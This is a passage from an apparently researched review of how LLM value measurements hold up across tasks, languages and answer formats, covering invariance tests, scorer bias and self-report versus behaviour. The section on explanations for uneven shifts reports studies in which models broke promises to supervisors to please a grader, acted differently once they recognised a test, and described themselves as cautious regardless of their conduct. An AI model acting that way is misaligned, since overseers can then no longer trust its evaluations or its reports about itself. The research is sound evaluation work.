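If scores are roughly normally distributed, these correlations imply that about 14% and 20% of pairs of models change order, compared with the 40% to 50% that Levy Yeyati and colleagues found. The studies differ mainly in how large the shifts were relative to the gaps between models. In Didenko and colleagues' full panel of 20 models, English scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.84, so the average shift was about a tenth of the range. On the Political Compass, the average economic shift between English and French was 1.8 points, more than the 1.4 points between the highest and lowest of the five models in English. The direction of the shifts also matters. Most models moved the same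 way in Russian, which helps preserve their order, while on the Political Compass some moved left and others right.

Tight clustering among models also explains an exploratory result from Trhlik and colleagues, who had nine models write texts in the five contexts and scored the texts for emotions and personality traits. The models' rankings correlated at just under 0.6 on average between contexts, but the median difference from a reference text was only 0.3 percentage points, and rankings change easily when models score nearly the same.

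Response bias may partly explain why the models' ranking held in Russian. The second option expressed the secular or emancipative value in 129 of the 141 scenarios whose direction Didenko and colleagues could classify, and they never swapped the options in the main study. A model that favoured the second option in both languages would therefore rank high in both, whatever its values. They found no substantial effect of option order in a pilot, but they give no figures for it and plan to rerun some models with both orders.

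Didenko and colleagues found that 11 of the 22 shifts in Russian were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests when they treated each response as an observation, but none were when they treated each scenario as one. The second analysis is the appropriate one for conclusions beyond these scenarios, because the 30 or more repetitions at temperature zero were nearly identical.

The same benchmark also varies the model's role in the decision, which is closer to a task context. Models chose the secular or emancipative option 57% of the time when acting as someone's agent and 80% of the time when judging another person's behaviour. Each role had its own scenarios, which may account for part of this gap. To allow for this when comparing model rankings between roles, Didenko and colleagues shuffled comparable scenarios between roles and calculated how well the rankings would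 agree if role had no effect. The expected rank correlations were about 0.80 for emancipative values and 0.56 for secular values, but the observed ones were 0.65 and 0.35. Role therefore changed the order of the models more than language did. On emancipative values, DeepSeek v3.2's average score varied by only 0.07 across the four roles, while GigaChat 2 Max's varied by 0.46.

### Which level of invariance do these results bear on?

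Didenko and colleagues reject measurement invariance because the scores shifted, but the trait may have changed instead of the scale. None of the four studies separates the two possibilities with a factor model or a test for differential item functioning. Their results bear on the levels of invariance as follows:

| Result | Level it bears on | Why it doesn't settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes change rank within a domain (Trhlik and colleagues) | Scalar | One trait can't reorder items with equal loadings, but the domain may involve several traits |
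| Utilities correlate strongly across prompts (Mazeika and colleagues) | Scalar, loosely | Widely spaced outcomes keep the correlation high when close ones change order |
| Models change order between languages (Levy Yeyati and colleagues) | Scalar, including equal intercepts across models | Models' traits may change by different amounts |
| Scores shift but models mostly keep their order (Didenko and colleagues) | Scalar for the shift; none for the order | The order can survive unequal loadings and intercepts |

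Levy Yeyati and colleagues come closest to item-level evidence, though they say they did not run a full latent-variable test. Five of the 18 economic items accounted for 57% of the total movement between English and Spanish. This suggests that some items work differently in Spanish, since a change in the trait alone would spread over all 18. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the Political Compass weights items unequally and noise would also make some items move more than others. The scoring uses the same weights in every language, which assumes the kind of equality that a metric test would check.

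These datasets could not support the full test sequence anyway. Five or eleven models are far too few to estimate how items vary together across models, and two of the eleven, Alice AI LLM and YandexGPT, gave identical answers. Treating repeated runs as respondents would not help, because Levy Yeyati and colleagues and Contreras all asked each item in a separate conversation, and the GYROval runs barely differed from one another.

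## Do ratings, choices and free text measure the same values?

The studies of task and language used the same questions in every context. In real use, a model seldom answers a questionnaire, so researchers have to infer its values from what it wrote or chose. For example, a researcher who wants to compare a model's honesty in coding and companion chat would have to work from code reviews and messages to a lonely user, and these two sets of text may have no question in common.

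### Linking scales that share no items

If two contexts share no items, an invariance test has no loadings or intercepts to set equal. An honesty rating of 4.1 in one context and a 62% rate of honest answers in the other could reflect the same level of honesty or different levels.

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) describes two ways to link scales in educational measurement, through common items or common examinees. On capability benchmarks, every model answers every item, so the models can serve as the common examinees. This works if a model's ability is the same across items, but a model's values may differ between task contexts. Suppose 50 models all become 0.5 units less honest in chat. Linking the scales on the assumption that their honesty is unchanged will make the chat items look harder and hide the drop in honesty.

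Common models can still show whether the order of models holds, but a claim about a rise or fall needs common items as well.

Changing the response format makes measurement invariance harder to achieve. According to the literature review by Didenko and colleagues, the survey researcher Chan showed that the layout of a questionnaire's options can change thresholds and factor structure as well as averages.

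### The same situations, answered three ways

In August 2026, Chetvergov and colleagues published STONIC, which uses the same 5,144 situations for ratings, choices and free answers. The situations come from four existing collections. *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) supplies 104, taken from chatbot conversations and advice forums, with five possible responses each. The other three collections cover risks from AI (3,000 situations), everyday dilemmas (1,360) and short moral choices (680), with two possible responses each.

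The study tested 35 configurations, each a model with fixed settings. Twenty were models trained to follow instructions and 15 were base models. Each model first rated every response separately on the six-point scale of Schwartz's questionnaire. It then made the forced choices, in both orders, and wrote the free answers described earlier. In the divorce situation, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to the response about personal growth and a support network but chose a different response in every comparison.

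To test whether ratings predict choices, Chetvergov and colleagues gave each pair a 1 if the model chose the response it had rated higher, a 0 if it chose the other, and 0.5 if the two ratings were tied. They averaged these scores within each collection and then across the four, so that the largest collection did not dominate. Seventeen configurations gave enough usable answers for an estimate, and all 17 scored above chance in every collection. Ten also met the study's conditions for reporting an effect, and their median score was 0.73. Because ties count as half, perfect agreement on 46% of pairs and ties on the rest would give the same score, so it doesn't mean that the models contradicted their ratings 27% of the time.

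The other 18 configurations include 14 of the 15 base models, most of which did not answer in the required format. The result therefore applies to models that follow formatting instructions well, and these may also be more consistent in other ways.

For each model, the researchers then built one profile of Schwartz's ten values from each kind of answer and correlated the profiles. Depending on the comparison, 17 to 23 configurations had enough data.

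| Profiles compared | Median rank correlation | Range across configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings and choices | .73 | −.38 to .95 |
| Ratings and free answers | .43 | −.48 to .66 |
| Choices and free answers | .50 | .13 to .70 |

With only ten values to rank, two unrelated profiles would correlate at .43 or higher about 11% of the time, so the figure for any single model is weak evidence. The .73 correlation between ratings and choices also had an advantage, because both used the same prewritten responses and the same value labels, which a program had assigned once. Any labeling mistake therefore affected both profiles. Free answers needed new labels, so the comparison with them lacked this advantage.

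The rating and choice profiles depend on how the responses to a situation differ, while the free-answer profile counts whatever values the model mentions. If both responses protect someone's safety, security largely cancels out of the choice profile, but a free answer about safety still adds to the security count. Achievement ranked last in ratings, ninth in choices and fourth in free answers. Some of these differences in rank could come from how the profiles are calculated rather than from what the models prefer.

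Results were more consistent when models chose between their own free answer and the prewritten responses. All 17 eligible configurations preferred their own answer. Chetvergov and colleagues scored each comparison +1 if the model chose its own answer in both presentation orders, −1 if it chose the other response in both, and 0 if its choice changed with the order. The median configuration averaged 0.79, which means it chose its own answer in both orders in 79% to 90% of comparisons. This shows continuity in behaviour, but a model could also prefer its own answer because that answer is more detailed or in a familiar style.

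Formats can agree better than this. In *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026), GPT-5.4 played 50 characters in 500 scenarios and either chose among three ways of handling emotions or rated all three. The links between personality and strategy were largely the same in both formats. For instance, conscientious characters showed their real feelings less. But the personas differed widely in personality, which makes such links easier to detect than differences between models' default values.

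### Why an 80% coverage rule?

No configuration met STONIC's condition for claiming that two kinds of answer share one value profile. The condition required usable data for at least 80% of the situations, and for at least 80 situations, in each of the four collections. The main scoring program found no value in 47% of the free-text answers. Chetvergov and colleagues treated those answers as missing because counting them as neutral would have invented data.

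The rule protects against profiles that describe only the answers a scorer can read. Suppose the scorer labels a share c of the answers, and a share s of those support security. The unlabeled answers could all support security or none of them could, so the true share lies between

cs and cs + (1 − c)

If 60% of the labeled answers support security and coverage is 53%, the share among all answers could be anywhere from 32% to 79%. With coverage of 80%, the range is 48% to 68%. Two contexts could therefore have the same true profile but very different labeled ones, particularly if the scorer recognises values more easily in emotional conversations than in technical ones. Requiring coverage in all four collections also prevents a good result in one kind of situation from being taken as evidence about the others.

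When a scorer finds no sign of a value in a text, this often does not mean the value is absent. The researchers read eight answers in which the main scorer had found nothing and another scorer had found a strong value, and all eight explicitly stated a value. In other cases the subject never comes up. *AI and My Values* (2026) compared people's survey scores with values that a language model inferred from their casual chats, and the model was at a disadvantage on values the person had never discussed. Ordinary coding work may likewise show little sign of benevolence even if the model is benevolent.

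Failing the rule is not evidence that the profiles differ, so the question remains open. Even ratings and choices, whose profiles looked most alike, failed it.

### When the difference comes from the scorer

Even with full coverage, a difference between contexts can come from the program that assigns the labels. Suppose a share p of answers are honest. The scorer correctly labels a share h of the honest answers and wrongly labels a share f of the others as honest. The rate it reports is

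reported rate = hp + f(1 − p)

Suppose half of a model's answers are honest in both coding and chat, and the scorer wrongly labels 10% of the other answers as honest in both (f = 0.1). If it correctly labels 90% of honest answers in coding but only 60% in chat, where models word things more gently, it will report 50% honesty in coding and 35% in chat, even though the model is equally honest in both. A scorer with the same error rates in both contexts would report equal percentages here.

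Chetvergov and colleagues ran five scorers on the same free-text answers. Two of the scorers first extract statements that express a value. Some scorers record whether a value is supported or opposed, and others record only whether it is present.

| Scorer | Answers with any value | Answers with several values | Top value overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted statements, support or opposition (ValueLlama) | 53% | 26% | Benevolence |
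| Extracted statements, presence (DeBERTa) | 96% | 0.3% | Universalism |
| Separate sentences, presence (DeBERTa) | 97% | 1% | Security |
| Whole answer, presence (DeBERTa) | 97% | 13% | Security |
| Whole-profile estimate (FULCRA) | 97% | 96% | Benevolence |

The first two scorers worked from the same extracted statements, but one ranked universalism first and the other ranked it second to last. Using the same DeBERTa program to score whole answers instead of separate sentences changed the top value in 18% of answers. If a researcher used one scorer for coding tasks and another for chat, these scoring differences would look like differences in values.

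Three people also labeled the values in 200 of the answers, 50 from each collection, and agreed moderately (a kappa of .415, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). FULCRA gave a higher score to a value that the majority saw in an answer than to one it did not see 89% of the time, though on only 91 of the answers. The second scorer in the table did so 78% of the time and ValueLlama 59%, where chance is 50%. The profile correlations of .43 and .50 rely on ValueLlama's scores, so they may reflect the labels as much as the models. Chetvergov and colleagues point out that ValueLlama was built to judge whether a text supports or opposes a value, rather than to detect whether the value is present.

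ValueLlama had done much better on its original test. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, found that it judged relevance correctly for 90% of 200 held-out items and direction for 91.5%. The items were short statements that each expressed a value. So a scorer's accuracy in one context is a poor guide to its accuracy in another.

Ye and colleagues also compared their method with questionnaires on 17 models. Scores from text matched Schwartz's circle of values more closely than questionnaire scores did, but the researchers suggest this may be because ValueLlama, which scores the text, has learned how values relate to one another. If so, some of the structure comes from ValueLlama and would appear in every context it scores. A test of equal loadings could then pass because the same program produced both sets of scores.

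### Testing the scorer as a rater

Educational researchers have a long-standing method for examiners who mark more strictly than others. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied it to nine language models that rated social media comments for hatefulness on ten items, such as whether a comment was insulting or called for violence. For a given comment, item and rater, the Rasch model they used is

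ln(odds of category k rather than k − 1) = θ − δ − α − c_k

Here θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is the item's difficulty, α is the rater's severity, and c_k is the threshold for category k. A rater with a high α needs more evidence before giving a more hateful rating. The researchers fixed θ and δ at values estimated from human ratings, so α shows how each language model differs from people.

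All nine models flagged hatefulness more readily than the median human. A constant difference in severity like this would do little to distort a comparison between contexts, but the comparison suffers when a rater's severity depends on the condition. Researchers call this differential rater functioning, the equivalent for raters of differential item functioning. To test for it, Sachdeva and Boudol either estimated severity separately in each condition or subtracted a further term, β, for each combination of rater and condition.

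One test reversed the order of the ten questions and left the comments unchanged. Four of the nine models became significantly stricter. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of moving up a category fell by a factor of 1.84, which turns a 50% chance into about 35%. Another test compared comments targeting different groups, and β differed significantly from zero in 82 of the 126 combinations of model and group. Every model flagged comments about Muslims more readily than its overall severity predicted, while most needed more evidence before flagging comments about gay people.

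The data are hate-speech ratings, so they don't show how large such effects are for value labels, but the same test applies. If θ is how strongly a text expresses honesty and the condition is the task, a nonzero β means that the scorer judges equally honest texts differently in coding and in chat. The result depends on the human ratings used to fix θ. If people are more lenient towards gentle wording in chat, a scorer that isn't will appear biased.

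Agreement between scorers can't replace this test. The language models agreed closely on the item about violence (Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was .76), yet the thresholds for its response categories were out of order. More capable models also tended to score more severely, with a correlation of .52 between general capability and severity across 33 models. Switching to a newer scorer halfway through a study could therefore be enough to change the scores.

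### Questionnaires compared with behaviour

Several studies have compared questionnaire scores with scores from scenarios or generated text. Some calculated correlations across values within each model, and one calculated them across models for the same trait.

| Comparison | Correlated across | Average or median correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Two Schwartz questionnaires (Song and colleagues) | Ten values | .74 |
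| Questionnaires and probability of writing a response (Song and colleagues) | Ten values | .28 and .31 |
| Questionnaire and scenario choices (*Knowing But Not Doing*) | Ten values | .32 in models, .41 in people |
| Questionnaire and free answers (Chetvergov and colleagues) | Ten values | .04 |
| Questionnaire and human-rated behaviour (Contreras) | 25 models | .09 |

In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) calculated how likely eight open-weight models were to write each response in *Value Portrait*. The models' results on two questionnaires agreed well with each other but poorly with these probabilities. The researchers think this is because it is easy to tell what questionnaire items measure. Models could usually identify the value behind an item on the 40-item Schwartz questionnaire (an F1 accuracy score of .68), but hardly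 ever the value linked to a *Value Portrait* response (.10). A model that recognises benevolence items can answer them all the same way without being benevolent elsewhere.

That explanation is plausible, but the measure of behaviour has its own flaw. Song and colleagues' formula uses the log-probability of a whole response without adjusting for length, and longer texts are less probable. If the responses for one value are longer, every model will score low on it. The items would then have different intercepts, which could lower the agreement with questionnaires whatever the models value.

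*Knowing But Not Doing* used choices among actions in 3,000 situations from Reddit. The correlation of .32 seems weaker evidence that models lack values when compared with the .41 for 47 people who did the same tasks, since we wouldn't conclude that those people have no values. The ten models also made nearly identical choices, with correlations of .99 or higher between any two profiles, while correlations between people ranged from −.79 to .98. The average human profile correlated at .99 with the models' average, so perhaps some actions were simply better advice. Whatever the reason, scenarios that every model answers alike can't show whether models that score higher on honesty in a questionnaire also act more honestly.

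Contreras compared 25 models' descriptions of their own habits with 2,500 answers to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of 300 answers. The average correlation across models was .09 (95% confidence interval −.07 to .18). Noise in the human ratings capped the possible correlations at .55 to .78, so it can't explain a figure this low. Only verbosity showed much agreement (.40), and even that estimate was uncertain with 25 models. Within the questionnaire, direct statements and short scenarios written to measure the same habits also produced unrelated rankings of the models, with an average correlation of −.07.

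Contreras also had three language models rate the answers. On responsiveness, roughly how engaged and adaptable a model is, self-descriptions correlated at .53 with these ratings and at .18 with the human ones. The difference was only just significant, in a single test. If the difference is real, language-model ratings would support questionnaire scores much more strongly than human ratings of the same answers would, perhaps because the self-descriptions and the model ratings reflect the same learned idea of a good assistant.

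### What a linking design would need

A researcher who compares ratings in coding with free answers in chat changes the format and the task together. Common situations can separate the two. A user who wants praise for a flawed plan, for example, can appear with a software design or with a plan to move in with an ex-partner. The same models then answer in both formats in both contexts. Here are invented rates of honest answers:

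| | Coding | Companion chat |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | 80% | 70% |
| Free answer | 65% | 55% |

Comparing choices in coding with free answers in chat gives a gap of 25 points. The full design shows that 15 of those points come from the format and 10 from the context. Researchers can then examine the 10 points with invariance tests on the shared situations. If free answers had fallen by 30 points while choices fell by 10, the scorer would be an obvious possible cause, because choices don't need one.

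STONIC found that the order of the options affected models' choices in all 18 configurations that qualified for that test, with models picking the first option between 39% and 66% of the time. A forced choice also turns indifference into a preference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) therefore compares forced choices with a version that lets models answer "equal preference" or "depends".

For free answers, the researcher needs human-checked labels in each context to estimate the scorer's error rates, h and f. Rearranging the earlier equation gives

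p = (reported rate − f) / (h − f)

In the chat example, the correction gives (0.35 − 0.1) / (0.6 − 0.1) = 50%, which is the true rate. But the result is sensitive to error in h. With 50 labeled answers in chat, 25 of them honest, the standard error of h is about 0.10, and an error of that size moves the corrected rate to about 42% or 63%. With 400 labeled answers, half of them honest, the range narrows to about 47% to 54%. STONIC's 50 labeled answers per collection are enough to compare scorers roughly, but too few for this correction.

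The same people should label both contexts, since a stricter group in one of them would recreate the problem. They also need to know whether to judge the value they see in a text or the value held by people who agree with it. These are different, and a link between contexts has to use one of them throughout. Han and colleagues asked people how close various texts were to their own thoughts and measured those people's values separately. Only 5% of the items from one labeled dataset and 10% from another appealed to people who held the labeled value.

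Researchers can also check the scorer alone with little effort. They can place the same answer in a coding transcript and a chat transcript, then have the scorer label both. Human readers should first confirm that the answer means the same thing in both transcripts. Any difference between the labels then comes from the scorer.

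## Does a failed test mean that the scale broke or that the values changed?

Common items can separate the effect of the task from that of the answer format, but showing what the task changed is harder. An invariance test alone cannot show this, whether the scale passes or fails.

### What the answers alone can't show

In the factor model, adding an amount δ (delta) to the trait gives

τ + λ(η + δ) = (τ + λδ) + λη

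On the left, the trait has changed by δ. On the right, the trait has stayed the same and the item's intercept has changed by λδ. The expected answer is identical. Suppose the average answers to a four-item honesty scale fall as follows between coding and companion chat:

| Item | Loading | Fall in average answer | Fall divided by loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
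| 3 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.5 |

The scalar model fits these averages perfectly and estimates that honesty fell by 0.5 units. It would give the same result if honesty had stayed constant and chat had lowered all four intercepts. Testing more models wouldn't distinguish the two explanations, because both predict the same data.

A response bias can look like a change in honesty even if the drops in item averages aren't exactly proportional to the loadings. If a bias lowered every item by 0.425 points, a 0.49-unit drop in honesty alone would reproduce each item's average to within about 0.08 points. A study of 50 models could easily miss a discrepancy that small and wrongly report a drop in honesty.

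The test can detect an uneven shift, but only relative to the items that the researcher holds equal. Suppose the fourth item falls by 0.75 instead of 0.35. Three different accounts then give the same average answers:

| Held equal across contexts | Change in the trait | Change in the intercepts |
|---|---|---|
| Items 1, 2 and 3 | −0.5 | Item 4 falls by 0.40 |
| Item 4 | −1.07 | Items 1, 2 and 3 rise by 0.57, 0.46 and 0.51 |
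| The trait | 0 | All four fall, by 0.50, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.75 |

Most researchers would choose the first account because it changes the fewest items, which is sensible only if most items are sound.

The choice can change a study's conclusion. In the dating-platform survey reported in *Delegation Asymmetry in Agentic Recommender Systems* (2026), two of seven items worked differently in Russian and English. The two groups appeared about equally receptive to other people's AI agents when the researchers held all items equal, but the English group's estimated average rose to 0.20 above the Russian group's when they let those two items differ. The first analysis hid this difference because English respondents had chosen the most negative options more often than equally receptive Russian respondents.

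Even the list of faulty items depends on the method. Borsboom (2006), in *When Does Measurement Invariance Matter?*, compared five analyses of the same data, from a 21-item cognitive test given to English- and Spanish-speaking patients. All five analyses classified only nine items the same way, five as sound and four as biased. Borsboom thinks they disagreed on the rest because they used different criteria for flagging an item.

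### Four explanations for an uneven shift

An item may mean something different in the new task. Borsboom describes two ways this can happen. One question on the cognitive test asked patients to repeat the phrase "no ifs, ands, or buts", and its Spanish translation was easier to say. This question can still measure cognitive functioning in both languages, so it can help to rank patients within each language. Another question, "What state are we in?", probably also depended on education, which distorts the ranking even within a language. Borsboom recommends fitting a one-factor model to each group separately to distinguish the two cases. Similarly, if an item about admitting mistakes also measures tact in companion chat, a single honesty factor should fit the chat answers poorly, provided models differ in tact.

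Some apparent changes in meaning are only effects of the prompt's wording. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave 13 small open-weight models five personas. They also used five equivalent versions of the persona's wording, the instructions, the item and the option symbols. For a substantial share of items, these superficial changes explained more of the variation than the personas did. A researcher could replace the five personas with five task contexts to see whether the task matters more than the wording.

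Another explanation is that the model is guessing what someone wants to hear. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what models believed about their grader, the automated process that scores their outputs, while keeping the task the same. They trained copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other set, these preferences were reversed. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task. A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in training, without safety training, broke the promise 87% of the time when taught that the grader rewarded completion and 9% when taught that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40%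 and 24%.

Honesty scores could differ between coding and chat simply because the two tasks suggest different graders or different user wishes. Researchers can check by varying the user's apparent wishes within each task. Suppose models average 4.3 in coding and 4.2 in chat when the user wants candour, and 3.7 in coding and 3.6 in chat when the user wants comfort. If 90% of coding users but only 30% of chat users want candour, the overall averages are 4.24 in coding and 3.78 in chat. Most of that 0.46 gap comes from what users want, since the gap is only 0.1 when their wishes are the same.

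The model may also recognise that it is taking a test, since models can often tell what a questionnaire item measures. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025), two large models did this almost perfectly for personality traits. Salecha and colleagues, cited by Contreras, found that models' answers moved up to 1.2 standard deviations towards the socially desirable end as the models saw more items. A questionnaire in the middle of a coding job may look more like a test than the same questions in a conversation. Højmark and colleagues changed models' beliefs through training partly to avoid this problem, but they found that models still sometimes treated the setup as a test and chose the answer that would look best.

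Finally, the model may properly give different weight to different parts of a value depending on its role. Honesty includes both volunteering unwelcome truths and not stating falsehoods. A good companion to a grieving person might volunteer fewer unwelcome truths while being just as careful not to say anything false. Scores on the items about unwelcome truths would then fall more than the other scores, even though every item measured what it should. The mistake would be to summarise both parts of honesty with one trait.

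These explanations predict different results when researchers change one thing at a time:

| Cause of the shift | Clarify the item | Change the user's wishes | Disguise the test | Observe ordinary conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item means something else | Shift disappears | Little effect | Little effect | No matching change |
| Guess about what is wanted | Shift remains | Answers follow the wishes | Little effect | Changes with the wishes |
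| Recognition of a test | Shift remains | Little effect | Shift shrinks | No matching change |
| Different weights in different roles | Shift remains | Little effect | Little effect | Matching change |

Several causes can operate together, and the boundary between guessing and role is not always clear. A model that breaks promises whenever it expects a reward for it is less trustworthy in those situations. But it would be misleading to say that coding itself had made the model value honesty less.

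### Models trained to differ by a known amount

Researchers can't learn an ordinary model's true trait level from its answers, but they can create models whose level they know, at least approximately. Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. Their first measure used documents to teach a model what one of these authorities preferred, then recorded how far its behaviour moved. The measure failed because behaviour moved by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described. The models had inferred that the authority they were trained to please would agree. When the researchers set two authorities' preferences against each other, the measure identified the right authority for all three models on short Python tasks. They could discover the original fault only because they already knew which authority each model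 was trained to please.

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between homes, loans and holidays using randomly generated numerical weights, such as how much natural light matters compared with quiet. The models could then report those weights accurately. This is good evidence that self-reports can reflect real preferences, although there is much less pressure to give a desirable answer about natural light than about honesty.

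Cho, Kim and Cheong (2026), in *FATE-5*, trained models to show personality traits at target levels from 0 to 100. The models' scores on two questionnaires left out of training correlated with the targets at 0.97 to 0.99, with a typical error of 9 to 12 points. But the training had included answers to two other personality questionnaires, which taught the models to report their targets. In conversations between two agents, language-model judges and people identified the agent with the higher target only 73% to 79% of the time (guessing would give 50%). The two results aren't directly comparable, since some pairs of agents had similar targets, but they show why a questionnaire can't be the only check on whether training worked.

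Training a model on one value tends to change others. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models on 49 values, one at a time, and measured the effects on 66 values. Training consistently increased the target value, but the similarity of two values' written descriptions barely predicted how training on one would affect the other (a rank correlation of 0.05). The best methods, which used the models' internal activity, reached only 0.45. Researchers who train a model to be more honest, for example, therefore need to measure whether it has also become less tactful, because tact could affect scores on the honesty items in chat.

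To test invariance across task contexts, researchers could train versions of a model to admit their mistakes in 30%, 50% and 70% of cases, with each version's rate the same in coding and in chat. They would check these rates against the models' behavior before giving them the scale. If every version scored 0.3 points lower in chat, the intercepts would differ. If the gap grew with the rate of admitting mistakes, the loadings would differ too. Training the models only in coding wouldn't be enough, because a smaller effect on chat scores could mean either that the scale was less sensitive there or that the training had only partly carried over. Even with matching rates, the result would apply to ordinary models only if they interpret the items as the specially trained ones do. None of these four studies compared task contexts in this way.

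### Behaviour that the score should predict

Researchers can also compare scores with how models behave in each context. In Contreras's study of 25 models, self-descriptions barely matched human-rated behaviour, and there was no sign of the mismatch in the questionnaire answers alone.

The result for guardedness, a tendency to be cautious and refuse ambiguous requests, is the most informative. People rated guardedness more consistently than any other behaviour in the study, and their ratings correlated at 0.63 with those of language-model judges. Models therefore differed visibly in guardedness, but their self-descriptions correlated at −0.14 with the human ratings. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it almost two standard deviations above average. Contreras suggests that training may teach models to describe themselves as careful regardless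 of how they behave.

Measures that didn't depend on raters gave similar results. Self-reported verbosity correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words a model wrote. The study used only 20 prompts to measure behaviour, and Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models. The study is strong evidence that self-description and behaviour don't match closely on average, but it can't exclude a moderate link for an individual trait.

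Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2026), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, found a similar problem with tests of sexism, racism and morality. They tested 17 models and compared the scores with behaviour in three tasks: writing reference letters for men and women, recommending neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and advising on moral dilemmas. The test scores correlated with one another much as they do in people. Models with higher racism scores also had higher sexism scores (r = 0.47), and models that valued fairness more had lower hostile sexism scores (r = −0.37).

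None of the tests predicted behaviour well. The correlations between test scores and behaviour were negative for sexism and racism, and negative or weakly positive for the moral values. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, had a low sexism score but filled women's reference letters with words about warmth and generosity, which can disadvantage women in hiring. Within model families, larger models tended to have lower racism scores but more biased housing recommendations.

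Jung and colleagues suggest that direct questions about sensitive subjects trigger safeguards that a request for a reference letter doesn't. This would also explain some of the expected correlations between tests, since a model trained to give acceptable answers would score low on both racism and sexism and high on fairness. However, the researchers used only one task for each subject, and counting words in letters captures only part of sexism, so a poor match between test scores and behaviour can come from a poor measure of behaviour as well as from a poor test.

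Neither study varied the task context, so neither shows whether scores and behaviour change together between tasks. A good match in coding wouldn't establish one in chat. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) describes a cautionary case from legal research. Vendors had advertised AI tools as free of invented content because of how they were built, but a later evaluation found it in more than 17% of queries. Reynolds recommends sampling directly from the setting that a claim is about, which for honesty means checking conduct in both coding and chat.

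### Equal measurement is not equal prediction

If two groups differ in their average trait, a scale that measures both equally well will generally predict behaviour differently in each, and a scale that predicts equally in both generally has a measurement bias. It is therefore usually a mistake to call a scale comparable because the same score predicts the same behaviour in both contexts. The psychologist Roger Millsap showed this in 1997, as Borsboom explains in *The Attack of the Psychometricians* (2006).

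This happens because scores contain error. Suppose a scale has a loading of 1 and a reliability r, the share of the variation in scores that comes from the trait. If the trait and the errors are normally distributed, the best estimate of a model's trait from its score is

expected trait = (1 − r) × average trait in the context + r × (score − intercept)

The lower the reliability, the more the estimate depends on the average for the context. Suppose r is 0.8 and a model scores 3.0:

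| | Coding | Chat, sound scale | Chat, biased scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trait | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Intercept | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.75 |
| Expected trait at a score of 3.0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

If honest conduct depends on the trait in the same way in both contexts, a researcher who checked only the predictions would reject the sound scale, because the same score predicts different conduct in each context. The researcher would keep the biased scale, which understates honesty in chat by a quarter of a point, because its predictions are identical in both contexts at every score.

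Borsboom complains that the main American standards for psychological testing, published two years after Millsap's paper, still described equal prediction as a broadly accepted definition of an unbiased test. Culpepper, Aguinis and colleagues (2019) examined both properties together in *High-Stakes Testing Case Study*, using data on a college admissions test from 176 American colleges and universities. Black students scored almost a third of a standard deviation lower in mathematics than white students with the same estimated ability. Nearly a quarter of the significant differences in prediction intercepts between groups were no longer significant once the researchers allowed for measurement error. This is expected from the formula, because a group's average matters only when reliability is below 1.

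For language models, researchers should therefore relate conduct to the estimated trait instead of the raw score. They also need to justify assuming that the trait affects conduct equally in both tasks, since coding may offer more chances to admit a mistake than chat does.

### One set of values or several?

Existing results give good reasons to suspect the scales, because response bias, option order, wording and question format can all change scores even when values stay the same. If these problems explain most context effects, better scales should make the effects much smaller.

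But a perfect scale might still give different results in different tasks. Trhlik and colleagues argue that a model has several stances, each tied to a context. They attribute this to models learning from sources with very different values, such as Reddit and news sites, and to later training that mostly changes style without merging these values into one outlook. Højmark and colleagues also treat the tendency to pursue a grader's approval as a property of a model on a particular kind of input. A model might reason about graders in coding tasks, where training often rewards passing tests, but hardly at all in ordinary chat.

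On this view, a model's overall honesty is defined only for a particular mix of tasks, so figures for different mixes are not estimates of a single true level. A model that is honest in 90% of coding cases and 60% of chat cases is honest 84% of the time for a company whose use is 80% coding and 20% chat, and 66% of the time for one whose use is 20% coding and 80% chat.

Researchers who study human values have a related dispute. Didenko and colleagues note that Christian Welzel, who created the index of emancipative values behind part of their benchmark, thinks strict invariance is too demanding a requirement for comparing countries. Sokolov found that the index lacks invariance across countries, except for the part about issues such as abortion. A failed test between two task contexts therefore doesn't prove that models lack values.

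Researchers could explain any shift after the fact by saying that a model has several stances. To be testable, this idea has to predict that new items and ordinary conduct in a context will show the same stance. The country choices that Trhlik and colleagues studied meet part of this standard, because all five models shifted towards southern countries in video scripts. But the researchers asked for these choices, so the results don't show whether the same models would favour those countries when a user simply asked for a travel video.

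## What can be compared when invariance fails?

A failed invariance test rules out some comparisons between task contexts but not others, depending on the step at which the scale failed. Researchers can sometimes make more comparisons by letting the parameters of the faulty items differ between contexts, and some survey researchers argue that comparisons do not require full invariance.

### What each failure leaves intact

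In the table, each row keeps what the rows above it allow.

| First test to fail | What a researcher can still say | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | How models answered each item | Item results for each context, without a common score |
| Metric | Which models score higher within a context | A separate score and ranking for each context |
| Scalar | How far apart models are, and whether one changed more than another | Differences between models in each context |
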